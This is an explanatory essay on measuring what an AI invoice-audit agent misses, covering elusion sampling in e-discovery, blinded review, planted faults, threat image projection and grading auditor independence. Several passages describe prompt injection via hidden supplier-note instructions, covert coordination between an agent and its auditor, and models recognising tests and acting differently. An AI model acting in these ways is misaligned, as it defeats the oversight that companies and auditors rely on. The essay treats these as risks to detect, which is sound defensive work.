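In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Lawyers often use technology-assisted review, in which software ranks the documents, people read the most promising ones, and the rest go unread. *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021), a court opinion, defines the "null set" as the documents that a search doesn't return or that a review identifies as irrelevant. Lawyers use a random sample of the null set to estimate "elusion", the fraction of its documents that are actually relevant.

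Elusion can be low even when the miss rate is high, if relevant documents are rare. In the invoice example, the agent missed 10% of the faults, but elusion is only about 0.1%. If the 450 faults it found were half of the total, elusion would still be only 0.9%. Lawyers therefore convert elusion into recall, the share of relevant documents found, which is one minus the miss rate. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which elusion is between 0.06% and 0.81%. This means the discarded documents include 60 to 810 relevant ones, and recall is between 83% and 99%.

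Courts sometimes order the test after a dispute. In an opinion published by FindLaw, Deal Genius had to redo its production for four search queries, which yielded 54 documents, and then sample the documents those queries had not matched. A decision summarised by the law firm Sidley puts the typical sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents, for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the upper figure to an "odd fixation" on 2,399.

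*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can estimate recall, and that it would be more direct to say "a random sample of size 2,400" than to quote a margin of error. This is good advice, because the 2% margin for a sample of that size describes the worst case, where half the documents are relevant, and is of little use for a fault rate near 0.1%. It would be much more useful to report that a sample of 2,399 cleared invoices with no faults supports an upper limit of 61 missed faults.

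Repeated testing is another hazard. If a sample contains relevant documents, some lawyers resume the review, then sample again until the result is good enough. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes them more likely to stop at a sample that, by chance, makes the review look better than it is. If the company's agent had missed 450 faults, a sample of 300 would be clean 6% of the time, but the chance of at least one clean sample in five attempts would be 28%. A company that reports a clean sample should therefore say how many samples it drew.

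### The Broiler Chicken protocol and its lessons

The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out a more demanding protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). A party that uses technology-assisted review must sample 500 documents the review identified as relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 that nobody read. It mixes the 3,000 documents, and an expert on the case codes them without knowing which group each came from or how anyone coded it before. The other side receives a table of the results and a copy of every unprivileged relevant document the review missed.

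According to the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important. An auditor should do the same with missed faults, since 50 duplicate invoices for £20 each matter less than one for £42,000.

In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, e-discovery consultant Douglas Forrest uses a hypothetical case with five million documents to explain why sampling all three groups is important.

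| | Reviewer accepted | Reviewer rejected | Nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample size | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread documents means treating the reviewers' decisions as correct, which gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. The full sample gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 95% range around the lower figure is only about 35% to 40%. The narrower test leaves out the 300,000 relevant documents that the reviewers had read and rejected.

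Forrest chose these figures to make his point, and he has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But he also cites evidence from real reviews. In a 2024 study by O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues, testing only the unread documents overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances, including one where it gave 91% instead of 55%. Grossman also wrote the Broiler Chicken protocol, so she isn't a neutral judge of it. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a sample of the discarded documents gave an estimated recall of 100%, while a blinded expert review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%. Redgrave attributed the difference to the whole process, including contract reviewers who had wrongly rejected relevant documents.

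The same thing could happen to the company if a second agent or a clerk dismisses some of the first agent's flags. The dismissed invoices then form a separate stratum, which staff also need to sample.

Even the Broiler Chicken protocol assumes that the collection is complete. Forrest notes that if keyword searches retain only 50% of the relevant documents and the later review finds 70% of what remains, the whole process finds 35% of them. An audit sample should therefore be drawn from the mailroom's register.

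### Who gets to see the sample

In *Comment* (March 2026), Neil Cameron objected to a mock hearing in which the judge accepted a generative AI review based on its recall and precision (the share of produced documents that are relevant). No court had yet issued an opinion on the practice, according to Cameron. In June, a court issued a decision in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's AI tool made the final relevance decisions and people reviewed samples of each type of decision. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, but the court refused because LinkedIn had met the disclosure terms the parties had agreed on and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency.

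That may be a sensible way to limit the cost of a lawsuit, but it makes things difficult for the plaintiffs. The elusion estimate is one of the few things that could have revealed a deficiency. Knowing that people reviewed samples is of little use to the plaintiffs unless they also know what those people found.

Other arrangements give the relying party much more. The US Department of Justice has its own staff review the validation sample, which generally takes them less than a day, so it doesn't have to trust the other side's reviewers. It still depends on the sample being drawn honestly. In *James v. Cerebro Systems*, according to the podcast host Kelly Twigger, the parties agreed on validation calculations specifically for generative AI and on disclosure of the prompts. Twigger says she would never have agreed to this. Producing parties often resist even the older kinds of disclosure,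 and Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote a legal primer that calls disclosure one of the most contentious issues in technology-assisted review.

### Back-checks on environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on re-checking auditors comes from human auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study done with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The plants paid auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than it would usually cost to take all the readings, so some auditors were probably making figures up.

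The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not when or where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

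Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard for particulates in the air, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. About 44% of the back-check readings were violations, so these auditors missed roughly two-thirds of them.

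Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The same rough calculation gives a miss rate of about 14%. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants improved, but the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the back-checks contributed. They doubt that back-checks would work well alone, because an auditor whom the plant chooses and pays still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent back-check, which is tentative evidence that back-checks help too, but neither comparison was randomised.

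Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the selection of better auditors doesn't explain the results. That is encouraging for using incentives with people. With an audit agent, the incentives have to reach the vendor instead. A company could link the vendor's fee to the results of human samples, which would give the vendor a reason to find and fix misreadings.

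Before the experiment, everyone involved suspected that the audits were unreliable, but they didn't know how unreliable. The back-checks also measured this, and they can measure an AI auditor's reliability in the same way. Invoices are easier to re-check than emissions, because a scan doesn't change in the ten days between the audit and the re-check.

### How often to sample

A sample provides evidence about the population it came from and the version of the agent that processed it. If neither changes much, the company can combine its samples. Twelve clean monthly samples of 300 would support an upper limit of about 41 missed faults a month on average, compared with 487 for one sample alone. But that average could hide a month with many more missed faults.

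Monthly samples also reveal new problems sooner than annual ones. Suppose a change to the agent raises the number of missed faults from 50 a month to 450. A company that samples 3,000 invoices every January could take almost a year to notice. If it samples 300 a month and investigates whenever it finds two or more faults, it has a 76% chance of noticing within one month and 94% within two. While the agent is working normally, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 26 months.

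The company should sample soon after any change to the agent's model, prompt or text-recognition tool, because the change can alter which faults the agent misses. Such changes matter more than the sampling interval. The vendor also needs to announce updates, or the company may unknowingly combine samples from two different versions of the agent.

Fiedler gives some evidence of how badly old measurements can transfer. He summarised a judge's quality as *J*, which in an audit is one minus the sum of the miss rate and the false-flag rate, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when it judged one model's answers but only 0.09 when it judged another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better one was worse.

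The correction divides by *J*, so a smaller *J* magnifies errors in the estimated rates. The invoice agent's *J* is about 0.89, so small errors would do little harm. In Fiedler's tests, the judge stayed the same while the material it judged changed, which is more like taking on new suppliers than updating the agent. Lee and colleagues' method still works when faults become more or less common, but only if the agent's miss rate and false-flag rate stay the same.

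Earlier samples keep some value after an update, because the company can run the new version on last month's invoices. Staff already know the status of everything the old version flagged, so they can count how many of the 450 confirmed faults the new version clears, then check any invoices it newly flags. If it clears 10 confirmed faults and finds 4 that the old version missed, last month's misses rise by 6, and an upper limit of 127 becomes 133. This comparison takes little human work, but it covers only last month's faults. It will also make the new version look better than it is if the vendor used those invoices to improve it.

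### Reviewers who defer to the agent

All of these limits assume that the reviewer judges independently. People may accept an automated answer that they would have rejected working alone, a tendency called automation bias. If reviewers caught only 20% of the agent's misses because they usually accepted its verdict, there could be up to about 2,434 missed faults, instead of 487, even if a sample of 300 was clean. The company could then be sure only that the agent had found at least 16% of all faults.

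Vaccaro and colleagues recently combined 1,955 results from experiments in which people worked with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This gives some reason for concern, because people who defer to wrong answers could produce this pattern, though so could people who overrule right ones. The study of students auditing a shopping assistant, described earlier, is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often the detector the students agreed with was right.

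Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison wasn't randomised. That finding fits a design in which the agent tests every invoice and people independently re-perform a sample. None of these studies compares blinded with unblinded review of an audit agent's work, so the main argument for blinding is that reviewers can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen.

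If the sample contains only cleared invoices, reviewers know the agent's verdict even if it is hidden. Forrest lists this as a possible cause of inflated recall, because reviewers who know that every document was previously rejected may expect to reject them too. The Broiler Chicken protocol avoids this by mixing accepted and rejected documents. The company could mix 300 cleared invoices with 100 flagged ones and give them to people who haven't handled them before. About 45 of the flagged invoices would be faulty, so reviewers would find a fault in roughly one invoice in nine, which should also help them stay alert.

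The mixed sample also tests the reviewers. If they find 36 of the 45 known faults, their catch rate is 80%, though it is probably lower for faults the agent missed. To measure how much reviewers defer to the agent, the company could show half of them a false "cleared" verdict on those 45 invoices and the other half no verdict. If the first group found 25 of the faults and the second found 36, the company would have good reason to hide the agent's verdicts from its reviewers.

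## Planting known faults to measure what the auditor misses

Randomly sampling cleared invoices is expensive because so few contain faults. In the running example, staff who re-perform 3,000 matches at £5 each spend £15,000 to find about three of the 50 faults the agent missed. Only 1% of all invoices are faulty, so staff would have to re-perform about 6,000 matches drawn from all invoices to see whether the agent caught each of 60 real faults. For a type of fault that affects one invoice in 10,000, they would need to re-perform 600,000 matches, a whole year's invoices, to see 60 cases.

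Planting faults avoids the search. Someone adds 60 faulty invoices to the month's batch and then looks up whether the agent flagged them.

### How to plant a fault

1. Choose the types of fault. Good models are faults that people found without the agent's help, such as overpayments that suppliers returned or misses from earlier human samples. The 450 faults the agent found last month are a poor source, because an agent that caught them once will probably catch copies of them.
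2. Make realistic cases. Staff can copy a genuine invoice, give it a new number and its own order and delivery record, introduce one fault, and put it through the usual scanner. They should make some clean cases in the same way but leave out the fault. An agent that merely reacted to signs of editing would then flag both kinds.
3. Insert the cases unannounced. They go into an ordinary batch and into the mailroom's register, so that a mismatch in the count doesn't give them away. Someone outside the team that runs the agent keeps the key, which lists the planted and clean cases. Sending a fingerprint of the key to an outside witness beforehand stops anyone from dropping an embarrassing case later.
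4. Score the agent's report against the key. A flag should count only if the agent identified the right fault. An agent that flags a duplicate because of an odd date was lucky.
5. Remove the cases. The payment system should block them from the start, and staff should take them out of the ledger and the month's totals after scoring.

### What 54 out of 60 shows

Suppose the agent reports 54 of the 60 planted faults, a detection rate of 90%. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for this rate, and it works better near 0% or 100% than the usual margin of error. For an observed rate *d* on *n* faults, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is

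[*d* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here it runs from about 80% to 95%, so the auditor could be missing 5% to 20% of faults. With 450 confirmed faults, that would mean roughly 20 to 115 more were missed. The upper end is similar to the limit of 127 from re-performing 3,000 matches. But this range applies to the real faults only if they are as hard to find as the planted ones and come in the same proportions.

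Suppose the 60 faults were of four types, with these results:

| Type of fault | Planted | Reported | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate with changed payee details | 15 | 15 | 80–100% |
| Goods billed but never delivered | 15 | 15 | 80–100% |
| Overcharge on a clear scan | 15 | 15 | 80–100% |
| Overcharge on a faded scan | 15 | 9 | 36–80% |

The overall figure is 90% only because staff planted equal numbers of each type. The same agent would find 80% of real faults if half of them were overcharges on faded scans, and 98% if one in 20 were. The company should therefore report the results by type. It should also plant more than 15 of any type it worries about, since an agent that misses one in five faults of that type could still find all 15.

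With planted faults, an evaluator can also count the faults that two auditors both miss. Among 60 planted faults, two auditors that each miss 10% would both miss 0.6 on average if their misses were independent, and 3 if the correlation between their misses were 0.44. With 600 planted faults, the expected numbers would be 6 and 30, which are much easier to tell apart.

### Clean cases and the false-flag rate

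An agent that flagged 90% of invoices at random would report about 54 of the 60 planted faults, but testing it on clean cases would reveal the problem, because it would flag about 90% of those too. An agent that never flagged anything would make no errors on the clean cases but would find none of the planted faults.

If the company's agent flags none of 60 clean cases, the 95% upper limit on its false-flag rate is 4.9%. Across 49,500 sound invoices, a rate that high would mean about 2,400 false flags a month. At its true rate of 1.1%, the agent would flag none of the 60 cases about half the time. So 60 clean cases are enough to expose an agent that flags indiscriminately but not to measure a low false-flag rate. The company already has a better estimate of that rate because its staff check every flag.

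Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a proficiency study in which Certisyn, the verification vendor mentioned earlier, tested its own instrument. The study consisted of 2,940 evaluations across 60 cases and four families of faults, with a detection floor for each family. The instrument raised no false flags on 60 clean control tracks, and an outsider can re-run a sample of the checks with a single command.

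The 2,940 evaluations provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they average 49 per case and repeated evaluations of one case are likely to succeed or fail together. If the clean tracks were independent, the lack of false flags supports the same upper limit of 4.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander present the study as an example of how to measure an auditor, not as evidence about AI auditors. The study did not include prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document to mislead an AI system), and its fault families differ from those in their protocol.

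Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a study that would come closer to measuring what an auditor misses. Researchers would plant several kinds of fault in test agents, including a supplier note with hidden instructions and a duplicate invoice with changed payee details. Audit agents would then look for the faults, with some sharing more components with the test agents than others. The results would show how often an auditor and the system it audits fail for the same reason, which Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume in their own calculations.

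### Rahman's answer to who monitors the monitor

Secret tests can also give people a reason to check carefully. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) uses them to address the strategic version of the regress. The working-paper version (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. Only Bob knows whether he has done it. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting that everything matches, Bob can make that report without counting. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to count.

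In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The payments in Rahman's main example can be restated for a person who reviews invoices. Let *c* be the cost of checking an invoice and *s* the share of invoices with a planted fault. The company pays *c*/*s* for reporting a planted fault and *c*/(1 − *s*) for correctly clearing a sound invoice. The average earnings per invoice are then:

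- checking: *s* × *c*/*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*/(1 − *s*) − *c* = *c*
- clearing everything without looking: (1 − *s*) × *c*/(1 − *s*) = *c*
- flagging everything without looking: *s* × *c*/*s* = *c*

Suppose checking an invoice costs the reviewer £5 and 2% of invoices contain planted faults. The company then pays £250 for finding a planted fault and about £5.10 for correctly clearing an invoice. At these rates the reviewer loses nothing by checking, and if the company raises both payments slightly, checking becomes the best choice. If only 0.2% of invoices contain planted faults, the payment for finding one rises to £2,500. Rare tests therefore need large rewards, which Rahman acknowledges may be unrealistic.

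The model also assumes that Ann keeps her promises about pay and that Bob doesn't learn when she has taken money. Rahman concedes that the contract is vulnerable to collusion, since anyone who knows about the test can tell the monitor the answer. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, concluded that when each monitor in a chain can strike a corrupt bargain with the next, monitoring is impossible if rewards and punishments are limited and the monitors have no ethical motives.

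The assumption that the owner requested every fault matters more for audits. It holds in Rahman's main example because the worker follows instructions when the contract succeeds. But if a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann takes nothing, Bob loses his wage for honestly reporting the mismatch. Real invoices also contain faults the company didn't plant, so it must investigate any flag that isn't in the key before counting it against the auditor.

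Rahman also explains why his solution doesn't need an endless chain of monitors. If a monitor departs from instructions in a way that never changes the pattern of reports, whatever the workers do, it still catches the workers just as often, so nobody needs to prevent the departure. If the departure does change the reports in some situation, the owner can create that situation as a test. This reasoning comes to an end when the monitor has only a finite number of options.

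An audit agent receives no wage, so these payments can't motivate it, though they could motivate the people who re-perform its matches, or its vendor if the fee depended on the results. But Rahman's reasoning about departures applies to software too. A defect harms the audit's results only if it changes a verdict, and planting the right fault will expose any defect that does, but it is hard to know which fault to plant.

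### Projected threats in airport baggage screening

Rahman gives several examples of secret tests in use. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers who check image quality occasionally receive images whose quality is already known. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage screeners' monitors.

Many airports use this second method, called threat image projection. The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. If the screener reports it, the system reveals the test, and the screener must examine the bag again without the projected item, because the bag might also contain a real threat. An auditor who plants a fault by altering a live invoice should likewise have the agent process the original.

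*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. The system projected threats onto 2.9% of images. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Reaching that reliability with 100 tests required tests hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of the threats on average.

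Reliability grew with the number of tests as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

A reliability of 0.8 would therefore take about 170 tests, and 0.9 would take nearly 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. These test counts depend on how much screeners differ, so they are not targets for testing an audit agent.

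The scores predicted how well screeners did when people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, which is the more useful finding for auditors. Buser and colleagues had results from nearly 1,200 of these covert tests, involving 474 screeners. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study they cite, by Mitroff and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one analysis but none in a second data set. A company could look for the same relationship by comparing how well different versions of its agent detect planted faults and real faults that people found independently.

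The airport's system recorded hits and misses but not false alarms. Some other systems insert complete images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure false alarms too.

Projected threats are also meant to keep screeners alert. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and projection makes threats more frequent and allows immediate feedback. Planted faults could do the same for people who review cleared invoices. But an agent that handles each invoice in a fresh session has no obvious way to become more alert, and the vendor could learn to recognise the tests from feedback on planted faults.

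Test results also have to reach someone who can use them. In 2016, GAO, the US federal government's audit office, found that airports had not sent all their projection results to the TSA's national database, although TSA policy required them to. Results were missing because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads, and the gaps limited the TSA's ability to use the data to improve training.

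### Tests that are too easy or too obvious

Baggage screeners have said that they sometimes spot a projected threat because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured this effect by giving 83 screeners a simulated task with 600 projected threats from a real airport. Threats were easier to detect when they were misaligned, as in one image where a laptop, watch and belt lay in line with the tray but the bomb lay at a different angle. Threats that seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe, were not measurably easier to detect.

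Misaligned threats appeared in almost one image in six. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. That bias is small, but artificial-looking images were much more common in some settings. In earlier work, they found artifacts in about 7% of images with the threat in a bag and 45% of those with the threat among loose items in a tray. A company might similarly find that its planted invoices look convincing for regular suppliers but not for new ones.

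An audit agent might also recognise that it is being tested and work differently as a result. Slater and colleagues call this evaluation awareness and describe it as a growing concern as models become more capable, citing a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues. They also cite Kissane and colleagues (2026), who found that auditor models produced more realistic test scenarios when given real codebases to draw on.

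In Slater and colleagues' audits, the judge models mostly gave the lowest possible score for evaluation awareness. This is only mildly reassuring, because the judges worked from transcripts and could have missed awareness that a model did not express. Adding a codebase raised the average realism score from 6.8 to 8.3 out of 10 for one pair of models and from 6.3 to 7.5 for another, but changed it little elsewhere. The judges agreed only weakly about realism, perhaps because most scores were close together. All these results concern models being audited. An audit agent that reads one planted invoice among thousands of genuine ones may have fewer clues that it is being tested.

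If the agent recognised some of the 60 planted faults as tests, its miss rate on real faults could be higher than the measured 10%, even if the planted faults were otherwise just as difficult. If it recognised 20 and reported all of them, it found only 34 of the other 40, a miss rate of 15%. If it recognised 30 and reported all of them, it found only 24 of the other 30, a miss rate of 20%.

The company can check for this by mixing planted faults with real ones that people found, then asking reviewers who don't know which are which to pick out the planted ones. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the agent is less likely to recognise the planted faults, though it may notice clues that people overlook. The company needs to remake or drop any planted faults that reviewers identify easily.

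### Faults that nobody thought to plant

Even a perfect score is little evidence about types of fault the test left out. In the consulting firm's case, staff who made test cases from the agent's outdated procedure would have treated the $45,000 invoice as sound. If they had used it as a clean case and the agent had flagged it, they would have counted a correct flag as a false one.

Some of the test's designers should therefore come from outside the team that configured the agent, and they should work from current policy instead of the agent's instructions. The list of fault types should also grow. When a supplier returns an overpayment or a sample checked by a person reveals an unfamiliar kind of miss, staff can plant variations of the fault the following month to learn whether the agent made an isolated mistake or regularly misses that kind of fault.

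## How the checks combine, and when they are worth their cost

A company could keep a witnessed log, run a second agent, re-perform a sample and plant faults every month. But some of these checks would duplicate one another, and a strong check often doesn't make up for a weak one.

### Grading independence on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, what components it shares with the agent it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The evidence axis is the four-level scale described earlier. The table gives the grades for the other two.

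| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Model family and version, prompts, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component, and a separate route to the data |

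In the invoice example, the agent under audit is the company's own audit agent, so the grades describe the checks on its work. A second agent gets at most 1 for shared components if its vendor won't disclose which model it runs on. A person who re-performs a match from the scan gets a 3 on that axis, though people and agents may still struggle with the same faded scans.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that one weakness is enough for somebody who wants an undeserved clean opinion. An auditor they control will sign anything, an auditor running on the agent's model will tend to miss what the agent missed, and false records can mislead an honest auditor with a good model. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator therefore gets 0 overall if it uses the agent's model and relies on the agent's own account of its work.

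This weakest-link argument is convincing when somebody is trying to cheat and can choose how. It is less convincing for honest errors, such as the 50 misread scans. A second agent that reads scans differently could find many of those errors, but protecting the log better would reveal none of them, even if evidence were the audit's weakest axis.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades, using a model of how many faults each combination would reveal. Taking the lowest grade overstated the worst-case result in 27% of combinations, while averaging the grades overstated it in 92%. Multiplying them overstated it in 16% but understated it more often. As they acknowledge, this is a good case against averaging but a weaker one for taking the lowest grade. They want audit reports to include all three grades, because audits with the same overall grade can differ greatly.

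### What the model predicts

Their example closely resembles the invoice company's. An agent matches invoices to orders and receipts, and an auditor looks for four kinds of fault the agent has missed or concealed:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops the agent from flagging a problem;
- a duplicate invoice with altered payee details;
- a log that an operator has rewritten;
- covert coordination between the agent and its auditor.

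For each fault, the model multiplies the chance that the auditor catches it by the chance that the audit team reports it. The result is zero if the evidence is too weak to reveal that kind of fault.

| Audit | Grades (control, components, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Covert coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attests to its own work | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
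| Internal team, agent from the same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, other vendors' models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| External firm, other vendors' models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

The 5.9% comes from two assumptions. If 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. If the internal team reports 60% of what it catches, the audit reveals 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%. The audit reveals no faults of the other two kinds because, in the model, they leave no trace in logs that the provider can alter.

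The external firm in the last row uses AI models from several vendors and a hand-written matching program. Under the model's assumptions, this combination catches 85.9% of hidden instructions and covert coordination, and the firm reports 90% of what it catches, so it reports 77.3% of them. On these assumptions, an internal team gains much more from changing its technology than from handing the work to an external firm that uses the same model family as the agent.

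Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from inputs they chose, not from measurements, and they warn that the results "should not be quoted as expected detection rates for any real system". With other plausible inputs, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the models from several vendors do no better than ordinary vendor diversity on faults that the matching program can't settle.

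The model also leaves out false flags and anything the human team would find by checking records itself. Leaving out the team's own checks makes the internal audit look worse than many real ones, since a team that opened some scans could find misreadings without the second agent's help. The zeros are also less certain than they look. For example, a rewritten log might disagree with the mailroom's register even if nothing in the log reveals the change.

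### A definition of a proportionate check

Independence grades leave out cost. A check is proportionate if it can be expected to reduce losses by more than it costs, and if no alternative use of the money would do better. The alternatives include more first-order work, such as producing clearer scans or having people match more invoices. For a check that finds faults,

net benefit = faults found × loss avoided per fault − cost.

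A check that measures the miss rate may find hardly any faults. Its benefit comes from how the measurement changes the company's decisions.

Similarly, the UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) allows an audit firm to tolerate a higher risk of errors from an AI tool if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is still lower than with the alternatives. So an agent with a 10% miss rate may be a good choice if the alternative is people reading only a small sample of the invoices.

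### What it costs to find the missed faults

Suppose each human check takes 10 minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, so each check costs $10. This is more than the £5 assumed earlier, to allow for disputes about flagged invoices. A second agent examines the 49,000 cleared invoices and wrongly flags 2% of the 48,950 sound ones, or 979. People must check these as well as any faulty invoices it flags.

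| Check | Missed faults found | Human hours | Cost | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent from the same model family | 5 | 164 | $9,840 | $1,970 |
| Second agent whose misses have a correlation of 0.44 with the first's | 25 | 167 | $10,040 | $400 |
| People match the 4,000 low-confidence invoices | 30 | 667 | $40,000 | $1,330 |
| People match a random 300 | 0.3 | 50 | $3,000 | $9,800 |
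| People match all 49,000 | 50 | 8,167 | $490,000 | $9,800 |

The two second agents cost about the same because people spend nearly all their time on false flags. If each missed fault costs the company $5,000, the same-family agent would save more than it costs, but it would still be a poor choice because the less correlated agent would find five times as many faults for almost the same price. Having people match the low-confidence invoices would also find more faults than the same-family agent, at a lower cost per fault. If an internal team reported only 60% of what the same-family agent found, as Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, the company would learn of 3 faults at about $3,280 each.

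These figures exclude the cost of running the second agent. At 10 cents an invoice, running it adds $4,900 and raises the cost per fault to about $2,950 for the same-family agent and $600 for the less correlated one. The false-flag rate can affect the cost even more. If the less correlated agent wrongly flagged only 0.2% of sound invoices, the human work would cost about $50 per fault instead of $400.

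A second check can even slightly raise the share of faulty invoices among those that remain. Suppose it catches none of the 50 missed faults but flags 979 sound invoices, which the company sets aside without review. The 50 faults are now among 48,021 invoices instead of 49,000, so about one in 960 is faulty instead of one in 980. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis by Toeda showing that this happens whenever a second check misses the same faults as the first and also rejects some sound items.

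### Combining the second agent with human work

The average cost per fault can be misleading when the company can apply a check to only some invoices. In the earlier example, 30 of the 50 missed faults were among the 4,000 cleared invoices with low confidence scores from the text-recognition software. Suppose the less correlated agent catches half of the missed faults in each group, and people catch every fault in the invoices they check. The company can then add checks in stages, starting with the cheapest per fault.

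| Stage | Extra faults found | Extra cost | Cost per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent checks the 4,000 low-confidence invoices | 15 | $940 | $63 |
| Second agent checks the other 45,000 | 10 | $9,100 | $910 |
| People match the low-confidence invoices it didn't flag | 15 | $39,060 | $2,600 |
| People match everything else | 10 | $440,900 | $44,100 |

How many stages the company should run depends on how much it loses from a missed fault. If the average loss is $500, it should stop after the first stage. Running the second agent on every invoice costs an average of $400 per fault found, but the faults outside the low-confidence group cost $910 each to find, which is more than the company would lose by missing them. The second stage is worthwhile at a loss of $2,000 and the third at $5,000. Matching everything by hand is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs more than about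 $44,000.

The log can also make human review cheaper, because a reviewer who finds one misread scan can use the log to find similar invoices. If there are 200 of these and 12 are also misread, checking all 200 costs $2,000, or about $170 per fault.

### Rare faults and irreversible losses

A second agent costs more per fault found when the first agent misses fewer faults. If the first agent had missed 5 faults instead of 50, the less correlated agent would find two or three of them but still wrongly flag about 980 sound invoices, so each fault found would cost about $3,900. The same-family agent would find one fault every two months on average, at about $19,600 each.

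A simple program may be a cheaper way to catch a rare fault with a known form. A rule that flags any invoice with new bank details needs no language model, and staff can confirm the change by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The rule covers only that fault, so it complements a broader check.

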